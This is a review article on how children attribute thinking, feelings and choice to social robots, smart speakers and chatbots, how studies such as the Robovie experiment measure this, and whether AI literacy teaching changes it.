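# Children's ideas about machine minds, and whether AI literacy changes them

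## What is measured when children are asked about machine minds

Many children now grow up with machines that answer when they talk, and since the early 2000s psychologists and computer scientists have interviewed children about what they think these machines are. The machines include social robots, which interact with people through speech, gaze or gesture, and conversational agents, which people talk to by voice or text. Conversational agents include smart speakers such as Amazon's Alexa and newer chatbots that compose their replies with a large language model. *The minds of machines* (Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir, 2023) reports interviews with 127 American children aged four to eleven about Alexa, the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and a small humanoid robot named Nao. One typical question was whether it is okay or not okay to yell at the machine. Two ten-year-olds said it was not okay, one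 because "the microphone sensors might break if you yell too loudly" and the other "because the robot will actually feel really sad".

Both children answered "not okay," but one was worried about equipment and the other about someone's feelings. An interviewer who recorded only the answer would have grouped the two worries together.

Researchers study what children attribute to machines and whether teaching changes it. An attribution is a child's judgement that a machine has some property of a mind, such as thinking, feeling or choosing. Researchers disagree about why children answer as they do. Some think the children don't know how machines work, some think they are forming a new category for machines, and some think the answers reflect a social habit that involves no belief. Each explanation has different implications for what a lesson can achieve, and choosing between them requires knowing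 what the interviews measure.

### Theory of mind

Interviewers took many of their questions from research on how children understand other people. Theory of mind is the ability to understand that others have beliefs, desires and feelings that may differ from one's own, and to use these to predict what they will do. Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*, write that it emerges at about age four and is refined afterwards. Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Childhood*, describes children as progressing gradually from understanding basic desires to understanding false beliefs.

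The false-belief task is the standard test of whether children understand that someone can believe something untrue. In the version that Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used in 1985, a child watches a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. The correct answer is the basket, but the child knows the marble is in the box and has to set that knowledge aside to reason from what Sally saw. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the start, so that a child who merely lost track of the story is not counted as misunderstanding belief.

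Most three-year-olds say that Sally will look in the box, although they can already say that another person might want a different snack than they do. Most children pass this false-belief test between four and five. Around five or six they understand that a person can feel one thing and show another, and by about seven many can follow a belief about a belief, such as what Anne thinks Sally thinks.

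This timetable complicates every comparison between younger and older children. A four-year-old who says a robot "knows" something may mean less by the word than a seven-year-old does, so their answers can differ because of their ideas about knowing as well as their ideas about robots. Manzi and colleagues also asked each question about a human, as a baseline, and their five-year-olds credited even the human with somewhat fewer mental states than the seven- and nine-year-olds did.

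### Agency and experience

*Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, by Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, builds on a 2007 study in which Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had adults rate the minds of more than a dozen targets, including people of various ages, a chimpanzee, a frog, God and a robot. The ratings varied along two dimensions, agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). The adults held targets with more agency more blameworthy for what they did, and thought that targets with more experience deserved more protection from harm. When Reinecke and colleagues interviewed children, they asked about self-control, memory, communication and planning to measure agency, and about anger, fear, hunger and happiness to measure experience. The experience questions are therefore the more relevant ones for learning whether a child grants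 a machine moral standing, meaning that its treatment matters for its own sake.

A child can attribute agency to a machine and deny it experience without being confused. Children can see evidence of agency when a smart speaker remembers a name or a robot vacuum turns at a wall. Nothing a smart speaker does is equally good evidence of hunger, and a child who connects hunger with having a stomach has good reason to think the speaker doesn't get hungry. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, for example, children credited an AI "SmartBot" with about as much agency as a woman named Ms. Shelby but with less experience. The opposite pattern also occurs. In Reinecke and colleagues' first experiment, children gave a toy bear an average of 1.25 for experience and 0.90 for agency on a scale from 0 to 3.

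Flanagan and colleagues ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, and obtained three groups rather than two: experience, mind and moral treatment. The groups differed between machines. "Getting upset" was grouped with hunger and pain when children were talking about Nao or the Roomba, but with thinking when they were talking about Alexa. So the same question may measure something bodily in a machine that has a moving body and something closer to an attitude in one that is mostly a voice. Two research teams that both report that children attribute "feelings" to a machine may not have measured the same thing.

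### Anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism means giving human characteristics to something that is not human. Animism, as Bharadwaj and Dubé (2024) describe it in *Weaving a Theory of Artificial Minds*, means attributing life to inanimate things. A child may think the wind is alive without thinking it is jealous.

The most widely used account of when people anthropomorphise is the three-factor theory that Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, use it to organise their review of 35 studies. The first factor, elicited agent knowledge, is what a person knows about humans. People know more about humans than about anything else, so they draw on that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar that acts. In Andries and Robertson's *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023),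 for example, some schoolchildren in Scotland explained that Alexa goes quiet after a user shouts because it is sulking. The second, effectance motivation, is the wish to understand and predict a thing's behaviour, and the explanation "it is cross with me" gives at least some basis for prediction. The third, sociality motivation, is the wish for company, and people who lack human contact are more inclined to treat an object as a companion.

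The theory predicts that children will rely heavily on their knowledge of humans because, as Bharadwaj and Dubé note, they know people before they know much else that responds to them. It also implies that a lesson on how a smart speaker works gives children something other than human psychology to reason with and makes the speaker easier to predict. The lesson does not make a lonely child less lonely, however. A child who says that Alexa is sulking may not believe it, and what researchers find depends a good deal on how they ask.

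### The instruments

Most of the evidence comes from direct questions. Manzi and colleagues showed each child a picture of a person and a picture of a robot and asked 25 yes/no questions about each, five apiece on perceiving, emotion, wanting and intending, imagining, and knowing. Each yes earned a point. The interview takes about ten minutes, five-year-olds can manage it, and it scores the robot and the person on the same scale. But it also makes children who have no opinion answer yes or no, and their answers then look the same as those of children who are sure. When Andries and Robertson offered "maybe" as a third option in their questionnaire, 37 per cent of children chose it when asked whether their smart speaker has feelings, more than chose either yes or no.

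Young children also tend to say yes. *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?* (2003) reports four experiments in which children aged two to five were asked comprehensible and incomprehensible questions about objects. The two-year-olds tended to say yes throughout, and the three-year-olds' results were mixed. Four- and five-year-olds showed no bias on questions they understood and tended to say no to questions they did not. This is fairly reassuring about interviews that start at age four, but only if the children understand the questions, and questions about machines contain hard words. Flanagan and colleagues had to define "programmed" for 16 children, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out a yes bias among their youngest participants.

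The best way to check whether a child's yes about a robot is meaningful is to ask the same question about things that plainly have no mind. In *Young Children's Indiscriminate Helping Behavior Toward a Humanoid Robot*, the interviewer showed children photographs of children, animals, robots and vehicles, and asked whether each one can think, can breathe and would feel lonely if everyone left. If a child says that the motorbike would be lonely, the same answer about the robot is weak evidence that the child thinks robots have feelings.

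Many researchers ask "how much?" after every yes. Flanagan and colleagues offered "a little bit", "a medium amount" and "a lot", which with "no" makes a scale from 0 to 3. Such a scale can show differences that yes/no answers hide. Reinecke and colleagues told children about a boy, a robot or a toy bear that someone pushed over or insulted, and asked whether this hurt the victim. The yes/no answers did not differ among the three victims, but the graded answers differed between the bear and the boy. A scale does not fix the faults of the yes/no question, though, since a child who says yes out of habit still scores at least 1. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 1 may come from a group in which everyone said "a little bit" or from one in which a third said "a lot" and the rest said no.

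When children understand a question in different ways, no scale can correct for that. In *Creepiness Creeps In*, Brink, Gray and Wellman (2019) asked participants aged three to eighteen "Does the robot think for itself?", and it would be surprising if the youngest and the oldest took that to mean the same thing. Reinecke and colleagues say they do not know whether "not okay" in their interviews expressed concern for the robot or had some other reason, such as the robot's value to an owner. To find out, they would have needed open-ended answers like those of the two ten-year-olds.

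A forced-choice task replaces the yes-or-no question with a choice between two answers. In one version, the interviewer introduces two characters, one who thinks the robot can feel sad and one who thinks it cannot, and asks the child who is right. The child can give either answer without contradicting an adult. A child may still side with the nicer-looking character or the one who spoke last, so careful experimenters vary which character holds which view and who speaks last. Flanagan and colleagues used a plainer form, asking whether the machine did it on purpose or by accident, and whether it is more like a person or a computer. Because the researcher writes both answers, a child who thinks Alexa is like neither a person nor a computer cannot say so. Flanagan and colleagues also suspect that younger children understood "on purpose" as "intentionally" and older ones as "by design".

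Sorting tasks need less language. In *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots* (2023), three- and five-year-olds judged whether robots, animals and artefacts have mechanical or biological parts inside. Their answers show whether they class a robot with machines or with living things, but not whether they think it has feelings, since a child may believe that something with mechanical parts can feel.

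Children give up nothing when they answer interview questions, so Reinecke and colleagues added a donation task. For each recipient in turn (a boy, a robot, a toy bear and a rock), the child had four tokens to keep or give away, and could spend the kept ones on a prize. Giving tokens to the robot is better evidence of concern than a kind word, because the child could have spent them, but it is still not very good evidence. Some children gave tokens to the rock. All the children decided in front of an experimenter, which may have made them more generous than they would have been alone, and a child may give to a robot because they like it, without thinking that it can be wronged. Reinecke and colleagues recommend that future experimenters let children donate in private.

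Observing children's behaviour avoids the problem of how to word questions. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) had 23 children aged five and six make up stories with a chatbot, with a parent, and with both. They counted the conversational turns in each session, adjusted for its length. These counts are hard to interpret because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to ask open-ended questions, which a child will answer whether or not the chatbot seems to have a mind. The number of turns bore no relation to how humanlike the children said the chatbot was.

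Kim and colleagues also recorded brain activity, because children of this age struggle to put thoughts and feelings into words. They used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, in which a cap shines light through the scalp and sensors estimate blood oxygen from the light that returns. The method suits small children because it tolerates movement. The study focused on the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is active when people work out what someone else is thinking. However, activity in that region does not reliably show that a child is thinking about a mind. In the same experiment, children with more activity there while alone with the chatbot also reported being more scared at the end of the session. Only 18 children yielded usable recordings. Activity was compared with each child's average over the three sessions, so the results show whether it was relatively higher or lower in a session,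 but not whether any session engaged the region in absolute terms.

These instruments all measure what a child already thinks. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi instead described robots to children as having different mental capacities, then measured how the children evaluated and trusted them. This design can show that attributing a mental capacity to a robot changes a child's trust in it, whereas an interview can show at most that the two are correlated.

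### AI literacy

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills a person needs to understand, judge and use AI systems. A lesson typically covers how a system takes in speech or pictures and learns from examples, what mistakes such systems make, and what happens to the data they collect. Children often train a simple program themselves as an exercise. A lesson requires far more of a child than a transparency statement, which is a sentence or two telling the child that a machine is a machine or lacks human mental capacities.

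An AI literacy lesson may not mention whether machines have feelings, so children may learn everything the teacher intended and still attribute feelings to machines as they did before. If the lesson does cover feelings, a child who has just heard from a teacher that computers cannot be sad knows which answer the interviewer hopes for. The child's "no" may then reflect a changed belief or only a memory of the lesson.

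## The view that children misjudge machines because they do not know how they work

Many people who design AI literacy lessons assume that children think machines have minds because nobody has explained the machines to them. On this view, a child who thinks Alexa is sad has made a factual mistake. The child hears a machine talk, does not know how it does so, and relies on what they already understand about people. Explaining how the machine works should correct the mistake.

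### Piaget's animism

The idea is about a century old. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget asked children whether things like the sun, the wind, a stone or a bicycle could feel a prick or knew that they were moving. In *The Child's Conception of the World* (1926), he called the tendency to say yes "animism" and sorted the answers into four stages. Until six or seven, children might attribute awareness to anything that was active in some way. Then they limited it to things that move, including the bicycle. At around eight or nine, they began to consider where the movement came from. They excluded the bicycle, because a rider has to pedal it, but still included the sun and the wind. At eleven or twelve, they limited awareness to animals.

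On this account, children correct themselves as they learn about causes, but the causes are hard to learn with machines. A robot vacuum cleaner passes the test that the bicycle fails, since it starts, turns and stops with nobody touching it. To rule it out, a child has to know about the sensors, the program and the people who wrote it, all of which are out of sight. Jayathilake and Ma apply the same reasoning to chatbots, which respond to a child and seem to direct themselves. Gökçe Şahin, writing for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, likewise expects the developing skills behind animism to lead children to see more human qualities in tools built on language models.

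The sociologist Sherry Turkle saw something like this in children playing with early electronic toys. Her essay *Cyborg Babies and Cy-Dough-Plasm* describes a seven-year-old named Robert who saw his friend Craig beat Merlin, an electronic game, with a trick. When Robert tried the trick, Merlin did not make the same mistake, and the game ended in a draw. Robert called it a cheater, threw it into the sand and said he hoped its brains would break. He was used to machines that did the same thing every time, and he could see nothing in this one that would explain the difference, so he explained it by a motive. Craig, who was six, and Greg, who was eight, dug the toy out and began correcting him. Craig was younger than Robert, so age alone cannot explain who corrected whom.

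Researchers have long disputed whether children's animism depends more on age or on knowledge. In 1985 the psychologist Susan Carey argued that young children give animistic answers because they know little biology, and that Piaget was wrong to infer an immature way of thinking. If animism belongs to a stage, a lesson at age five comes too early, but a gap in knowledge can be filled as soon as a child can follow the explanation. *Searching for Signs of Intelligent Life* (2005), a thesis, asked 60 children aged four to seven about the intellectual, psychological and biological characteristics of eight entities. If children judge robots by their ideas about living things, those who think a robot is alive should also tend to think it intelligent. If they judge by experience, their answers should depend on how much contact they have had with robots. The results pointed to a relationship between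 judgements of life and intelligence, so a lesson about robots may have to deal with what a child thinks it means to be alive.

### From the device to the programmer

In the mid-1990s the psychologists Scaife and van Duuren studied what children believe about computers, including whether they have brains. In one study, 60 children aged five to eleven and a group of adults judged whether a person, a robot, a computer and a doll could do many different things, and explained their answers. Their reasons differed surprisingly little from one object to another, but older children better understood what a clever machine is. In another study, 230 children aged seven to eleven each wrote a story about a computer, a robot or a mountain bike. Judging by the pronouns and verbs they used, children of every age wrote about the computer and the robot as if they were alive more than they did about the bike.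 The younger children described what the computers and robots looked like, while the older ones more often wrote that people can program them.

Druga and Ko (2021), in *How do children's perceptions of machine intelligence change when training and coding*, conclude from this work that programmability can move children's ideas about intelligence away from the device and towards its programmers. If a robot says "ouch" when pushed, a child who knows nothing about programs hears a complaint. Once the child knows that an engineer wrote the line, the "ouch" shows that the engineer wanted the robot to sound hurt, and is no longer evidence of pain.

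Some children reason from how AI is made without being prompted. Kasinidou, Kleanthous and Otterbacher (2026), in *What Do Children Think About AI?*, asked 233 pupils aged nine to twelve in Cyprus to define AI. One wrote that it is very smart "but not smarter than a human because the human programmed it". Another defined it as a digital object that "thinks by itself", and 68 said they did not know what it was. Only seven definitions mentioned that humans develop AI, though a child may know that people write programs and not think to include it in a definition.

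The first pupil's inference is also faulty. A chess program can beat the people who wrote it, so a child who learns that a machine has a programmer has learned nothing about how capable it is. The explanation also fits older machines better than newer ones. Somebody wrote the robot's "ouch", but nobody wrote the particular reply that a language-model chatbot gives to a child's question. A child who asks who put the intelligence there will need a longer answer, about training data and the patterns a model learns from it.

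The evidence from the 1990s is also limited because it compares children of different ages. Eleven-year-olds know more than seven-year-olds about programming, but they also know more about minds and write better stories. A stronger test is to teach children to program and see what changes. Druga and Ko did this over four weeks and found that the children were more sceptical of some of the devices' abilities afterwards.

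### Learning from a chatbot's mistakes

Children might also improve their ideas without a teacher. San Hong, Yejin Kang and Woojin Park have proposed what they call a neo-Piagetian framework, which Jayathilake and Ma summarise. In this framework, users of conversational agents, particularly children, pass through stages of understanding AI that parallel Piaget's stages of general development. At the first stage, they think animistically and treat the AI as a social peer. At the second, they know what it is useful for but not how it works. At the third, they can reason abstractly about the underlying computation.

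Surprise moves a user from one stage to the next. Piaget distinguished assimilation, fitting a new event into an existing idea, from accommodation, changing the idea because the event will not fit. A child might ask a chatbot about a favourite book and get a confident account of a chapter that does not exist. A friend who had read the book would not do that. Hong and colleagues argue that such failures create a conflict that forces the child to revise their model of the chatbot. On this view, the child's anthropomorphism is a sign of the current stage and should fade with use. The proposal is conceptual, and the three presented it in November 2025 at a CIKM workshop, *Human-Centric AI* (2025), whose organisers invited early-stage work.

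Failures can lower children's expectations. In *AI just keeps guessing* (2025), children solved visual puzzles and then watched a generative AI system attempt them. They expected it to succeed at first and found its mistakes very funny. By the tenth puzzle, a girl named Hana predicted, "Maybe it can solve the puzzle faster but incorrectly." In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024), students who played a guessing game about ChatGPT's answers were also surprised when it got a sum wrong. One called it "very shocking". Another had reasoned beforehand that the answer was probably right because calculators have done such sums for years. That student didn't know how ChatGPT works, as the view holds, but reasoned about it by comparing it to a calculator rather than a person.

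Other children keep their model of the machine when it fails. In *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025), children credited conversational agents with thoughts and perspectives like other people's, though there were no reports that they credited them with feelings. When an agent did not understand, some broke the request into pieces, and many carried on talking to it after repeated failures. Jayathilake and Ma found across their 35 studies that children also explain breakdowns in conversation in human terms, as did the Scottish schoolchildren who thought a silent Alexa was sulking. Piaget would have called this assimilation. For the neo-Piagetian proposal to work, failures must eventually lead children to abandon such explanations, but one like "it's sulking" can account for a great many failures.

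A machine's wrong answers are evidence about its agency but only weak evidence about its experience, since a classmate who gets every puzzle wrong can still be lonely. So a child may learn from a chatbot's errors that it is unreliable and still think that it minds being shouted at. As chatbots improve, they also make fewer of the obvious errors that this kind of learning depends on.

### What curriculum frameworks ask schools to teach

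Advocates of AI literacy mostly hope to teach children directly how the machines work. Kasinidou and colleagues call the tendency to assign human-like characteristics or intelligence to AI a recurring misconception, and *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* uses the same term for children's belief that an agent has thoughts. In *It's like a giant brain with a keyboard*, researchers interviewed children aged five to eight about computers, repeating a study from thirty years earlier. The children had sensible ideas about what computers are good for but knew few facts about how they work. The researchers concluded that schools should teach this, because children will not pick it up from regular exposure. *Developing a holistic AI literacy framework for children* (2025) accordingly makes "AI mechanics" (input, learning procedure and output) one of three dimensions of what children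 should learn.

The European Commission and the OECD give the most prominent statement of this view in their AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools, the final version of which they published on 18 June 2026. Rowe (2026) reports in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the 2025 draft. Rowe writes that the framework's competences reinforce the message that AI systems "are not human and cannot replace human judgment, care, or relationships".

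One of the 19 competences in the AILit Framework concerns how pupils talk about machines. At the basic level, pupils should know that AI is a "nonhuman tool" that produces outputs from patterns in data and lacks authentic understanding. A teacher introduces phrases such as "AI thinks" and "AI understands", and the class decides which are misleading and finds more accurate ones. At the intermediate level, pupils make a poster, video or podcast to correct a myth common among their classmates. At the advanced level, they explain how AI systems work in language that "does not attribute human traits or abilities", and compare the design choices that make some systems seem friendly or human-like.

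The framework also lists the knowledge its competences rest on, including the statements that "AI is not human" and that it "lacks emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking, context and originality", although its outputs simulate them. This list combines two kinds of claim. Emotions belong to experience, but critical thinking and originality are closer to agency, and people judge them largely by what a system can do. The claim about originality is already hard to defend for the strongest systems of 2026. A pupil who has learned both kinds of claim as one lesson may reject both after using a chatbot that reasons well. *It's like a giant brain with a keyboard* was more cautious and treated whether computers can think as a thorny question to discuss with children.

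The exercise on phrasing carries a different risk, that pupils will change what they say to an interviewer and not what they believe.

### What the view predicts

If this view is right, children should attribute less of a mind to machines as they get older and learn more. A decline with age would be weak evidence on its own, since almost everything about children changes with age. A better test is to compare children of the same age. Those who understand a machine better should attribute less of a mind to it.

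If this view is right, lessons about how machines work should also lead children to attribute less of a mind to them. Explaining how a machine works should do more than just saying it has no feelings, which leaves its behaviour as puzzling as before. Kasinidou and colleagues note that AI courses sometimes improve children's conceptions only slightly, and suggest that this may be because the courses concentrate on technical skills such as programming. This is a problem for the view, because learning to program was supposed to lead children to credit the programmer, not the device, with the intelligence. A defender can always say that a lesson failed because it taught the wrong thing, so to test the view fairly, researchers have to measure what children understood as well as what they attribute to the machine. The view fails if children come to understand the machine and still credit it with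 as much of a mind as before.

Finally, if this view is right, children's behaviour should change with their beliefs. A child who no longer thinks that a smart speaker has feelings should have less reason to apologise to it, and one who learns that a chatbot does not understand should rely on it and confide in it less.

### Adults who know better

The main objection to the view is that adults also respond socially to machines, including adults who know how the machines work. The children Piaget studied had given up their animism by about twelve. Yet when Etzrodt and Engesser (2021), in *Voice-based agents as personified things*, surveyed 853 and then 435 people aged 17 to 65 about Alexa and the Google Assistant, using Piaget's distinction between things and persons, most classed the assistants as what the researchers call personified things rather than mere things. People who had used the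 assistants regularly were more inclined to credit them with agency and mind, which is the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity reduced anthropomorphism.

One reply is that most adults do not know how voice assistants work either. The interviews with five- to eight-year-olds suggest that regular use of a device teaches people little beyond what to say to it. Druga and Ko cite research in which a 15-minute tutorial noticeably improved adults' understanding of systems such as music recommenders, so those adults can hardly have understood them well beforehand. This is a good answer to the survey, which did not select people for their expertise, but it does not explain why a software engineer, who does know how computers work, swears at a frozen laptop.

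To explain the engineer who calls a laptop stubborn, defenders of this view need to separate the reaction from the belief. If asked, the engineer would say that the laptop is not really being stubborn. Knowledge has corrected the belief but left the habit of speech. This seems right, but it means the view no longer predicts behaviour. If adults go on treating machines socially even when they are sure the machines have no minds, then a child who has learned the same lesson may go on apologising to Alexa and telling it secrets.

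## The view that children put machines in a category of their own

Since 2004, the University of Washington psychologist Peter Kahn, Rachel Severson and their colleagues have suggested that a child who says a robot is not alive but can be sad may be forming a new category for it, neither living thing nor object. They doubt that such answers must be mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge about machines.

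Philosophers and psychologists call the broadest classes into which people sort things ontological categories. Children learn early to separate living things from artefacts. Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, review studies in which three-year-olds say that animals grow, breathe and can have feelings and that objects do not. Being alive and having feelings go together in these answers, but not in children's answers about robots. Children as young as four rarely call a robot alive, but many say that it can think and feel. Kahn compares this to asking someone whether an orange object is red or yellow. The person may say neither, or both, because orange is a colour of its own.

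Severson and Carlson list the evidence researchers would need to show that such a category had emerged. Children would have to attribute properties of both living things and objects to the same robot, and mean it, not just be pretending. They might think that a robot's abilities do the same job as a person's but work differently, much as a child can know that fish have gills and people have noses and think it wrong to stop either from breathing. These mixed judgements would have to last as children grew up, and be more common among children who grew up with more sophisticated robots than in earlier generations.

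### The Robovie experiment

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) report the best-known experiment on the question in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now*. They recruited 90 children, 30 each at ages nine, twelve and fifteen. Each child spent about fifteen minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels with two arms and a movable head.

Robovie greeted the child by name, shook hands and, beside an aquarium, talked about its interest in coral. It asked the child to move a ball out of its way. It complimented the child's shoes but wrongly called them orange, then apologised and explained that it did not see colours well. They played I Spy, and Robovie asked for a hug. In the next round, while Robovie was guessing, a second experimenter came in and told it that it had to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it had not had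 enough chances to guess. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that none of this mattered to it. Robovie said that it did matter and that the remark hurt its feelings. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, it said that it was scared of being alone in the dark.

A hidden operator controlled Robovie throughout, because the researchers wanted behaviour that no robot of the time could produce on its own and wanted every child to have nearly the same session.

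Nearly all the children shook Robovie's hand, and 94 per cent hugged it. More than half did not correct the mistake about the shoes, and over a third of those said later that they had wanted to be polite or had found the situation awkward. One had only just met Robovie and didn't want to "embarrass him". When the experimenter took Robovie to the closet, however, speaking up would have meant contradicting an adult, and the researchers recorded a spoken response from at most 4 per cent of the children.

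A 50-minute interview followed. The percentages below show the share of children who clearly gave each answer. The researchers counted children who were undecided or gave an in-between answer as not having given that answer.

| Answer about Robovie | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is intelligent | 93 | 73 | 70 | 79 |
| It has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| It can be sad | 70 | 73 | 46 | 64 |
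| It can be my friend | 83 | 87 | 60 | 77 |
| I could trust it with a secret | 60 | 60 | 50 | 57 |
| It was wrong to put it in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| It was wrong to stop its turn in the game | 70 | 93 | 57 | 73 |
| A person cannot own it | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| It should have a vote in US presidential elections | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |
| It should receive pay for its work | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |

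The researchers also asked about putting a person or a broom in the closet. Almost every child (98 per cent) said it would be wrong to do this to a person, every child said it was fine to do it to a broom, and the results for Robovie fell in between. A child might say "not all right" out of concern for expensive equipment, so the researchers set a stricter test of moral reasoning. The child also had to say that it would be wrong in a country where people put robots in closets all the time, and give a reason about fairness or harm to Robovie. By this test, 31 per cent objected on moral grounds to putting Robovie in the closet, compared with 74 per cent for a person.

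Most children thought that Robovie deserved fair treatment but not rights. While 88 per cent agreed with Robovie that stopping its turn was unfair, only 11 per cent said that a person could not sell it. Many people take a similar view of dogs, which they buy and sell but think it wrong to treat cruelly.

To take human interests out of the question, the researchers asked the children to imagine aliens arriving on an Earth with no people, only robots like Robovie. Seventy-nine per cent said it would be wrong for the aliens to crush Robovie and recycle the material, and 63 per cent said it would be wrong to sell Robovie. The children may have thought that robots matter for their own sake when they have no human owners, or that the aliens had no right to sell something that did not belong to them.

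The hidden operator makes the results harder to interpret. At the end, the interviewer mentioned another child who thought that a person at a computer was controlling Robovie, and 81 per cent of the children said that this child was wrong. *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will* (Flanagan and Kushnir, 2022) cites a 2016 experiment in which five- and seven-year-olds credited a robot dog that moved by itself with more feelings than one that a person steered by remote control. So someone who holds that children lack knowledge can argue that the children who met Robovie reasoned well from a false premise that the researchers had given them. The researchers told the children about the operator only after the interview, so nobody knows how they would have answered if they had known.

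The fifteen-year-olds' answers also fit the new-category view poorly. Kahn and colleagues write that more than half of them still saw Robovie as "a mental, social, and partly moral other". Yet fewer than half said that it had feelings or could be sad, and only 37 per cent objected to putting it in the closet. A cluster analysis, which grouped the children by the similarity of their answers, placed 14 of the 30 fifteen-year-olds in the group that attributed least to Robovie, compared with 11 of the 60 younger children. The study had no adult group, so it is unclear whether the decline continues after fifteen or teenagers are just the most sceptical age group.

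### Whether experience changes what "human" means

The children in the Robovie study met the robot once, but many children now hear a smart speaker every day from infancy. Festerling and Siraj (2021) argue in *Anthropomorphizing Technology* that this could change the standard by which researchers judge these children. They start from the three-factor theory, which holds that people make sense of unfamiliar things using what they know about humans, and children learn much of this from experience. A child who has always lived with a talking speaker may come to think of talking as something that both people and speakers do. If so, an adult who says that the child is treating the speaker as human is applying an older idea of what is special about humans, which the child never had.

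Festerling and Siraj draw on pragmatism, particularly William James's idea that concepts are tools people judge by their usefulness. On this view, people draw the line between human and non-human for practical purposes, so a child who draws it elsewhere has not necessarily made a mistake. They say they cannot prove that experience with voice assistants moves the line, but they offer two studies in support. One, of patients with damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, suggests that people anthropomorphise partly through learned knowledge. In the other, by Brink and colleagues, children began to find very humanlike robots creepy only in middle childhood, which suggests that they first have to learn what to expect of people and machines.

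Children seem to expect different things from voice assistants than from people. They credit assistants with speed and accuracy about facts, and people with common sense and creativity. In one study, children wanted an assistant to make them laugh, for instance with farting noises, but found the idea of the assistant itself laughing very disturbing.

The argument works better for talking than for feeling. If machines talk, it is no longer a mistake to think that non-humans can talk. But a change in a child's idea of humans does not change whether shouting hurts Alexa. Festerling and Siraj want researchers to worry less about whether children's understanding of technology is objectively true, but a teacher can hardly do that when a pupil tells a chatbot secrets because the pupil thinks it cares.

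Festerling, Siraj and Malmberg (2022) later tested whether experience with voice assistants makes a difference. *Exploring children’s exposure to voice assistants* surveyed 143 American children aged seven to eleven, each with a parent. The children looked at pictures of nine kinds of thing, including humans, cats, robots and voice assistants, and ticked those that had each of fifteen properties. Five properties were biological, such as growing, five concerned intelligence, such as learning, and five concerned what the researchers called psychology, such as feeling happy or sad. Voice assistants averaged 0.28 out of 5 for biology, 1.87 for intelligence and 0.78 for psychology. This fits the mixture that Kahn and Severson describe, except that the children attributed little feeling to voice assistants.

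The researchers also scored each child's exposure to voice assistants from 0 to 7. More exposure went with slightly higher psychology scores for the technologies, but exposure accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation and was not significantly related to the other two scores. Children with more exposure also separated technology from living things more sharply on psychology, though the link with exposure disappeared once the researchers allowed for how much the children liked technology.

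This result counts against the idea that experience reshapes children's categories, but the test was weak. About two-thirds of the children scored 5 or more for exposure, which left relatively few with little exposure for comparison. The answers were also noisy. On average, children ticked only 3.73 of the five biological properties for humans, who have all five.

### Whether robots can choose

Adults generally think a machine that follows its programming is not choosing. If children are forming a category that combines traits adults keep separate, their ideas about whether machines choose are a good place to look for it.

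Flanagan and Kushnir review how children's idea of choice develops. Four-year-olds know that nobody can choose to fly, but they also think people cannot choose to resist tempting food. As they get older, they increasingly accept that people can act against what they want.

In a 2021 experiment that Flanagan and Kushnir describe, five- to seven-year-olds and adults heard about a robot that always played science games because it was programmed to, or a boy who always played them because he liked them. Both age groups expected the robot and the boy to pick the science game over a history game. When the science game was broken, the children expected the robot to switch to the history game, but the adults did not. In another version, a playmate disliked science games and cried when she played them. Adults expected the boy, but not the robot, to take this into account. Half the children expected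 the robot to change games.

Flanagan and colleagues got a similar result when they asked about Alexa, the Roomba and Nao. Children aged four to seven were more likely than those aged eight to eleven to say that a machine could do something other than what it was programmed to do, such as clean the kitchen instead of the bedroom. Children come to see robots as less free over roughly the same years that they come to see people as freer.

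Flanagan and Kushnir offer two readings. The first, which they say fits their data, is that children may grow out of the idea that robots choose, as today's adults presumably did. But the studies compared children of different ages at one time, so they cannot show what today's five-year-olds will think at thirty. The second reading is that those children might come to believe in "free, programmed robots", which have a program and also make some kind of choice. Culture shapes beliefs about other unusual agents. For example, children's religious upbringing affects the age at which they think God can do impossible things.

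Both readings depend on children knowing what a program is. Flanagan and Kushnir knew of no research on this, and without it a child's "yes, it could choose" is hard to interpret. A child who thinks a program is a list of favourite activities can say that a robot is both programmed and free without combining ideas that adults keep separate.

### What the view predicts

If children are forming a new category for machines, learning more should refine the traits they attribute to machines, not remove them all. A child who learns how a smart speaker works should stop saying that it is alive, but may still call it clever, or even a friend. Bernstein and Crowley's 2008 study fits this. Children with more experience of robots were less likely to call a robot alive and more likely to say it had a kind of intelligence different from that of humans or animals. Children with little experience tended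 to think it both alive and intelligent. But these results also fit the view that children simply learn the facts, since a robot is not alive and can do some clever things.

The view also predicts that experience will produce lasting mixed judgements, but the evidence is divided. The fifteen-year-olds granted Robovie less than the younger children did. In an earlier study of the robot dog AIBO, however, 74 per cent of children aged seven to fifteen said that it could have feelings and 21 per cent that it was alive, with no significant difference by age. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, age made no difference to how much agency or experience children credited to the SmartBot. The researchers suggest that the usual decline with age may come later when a machine has no body.

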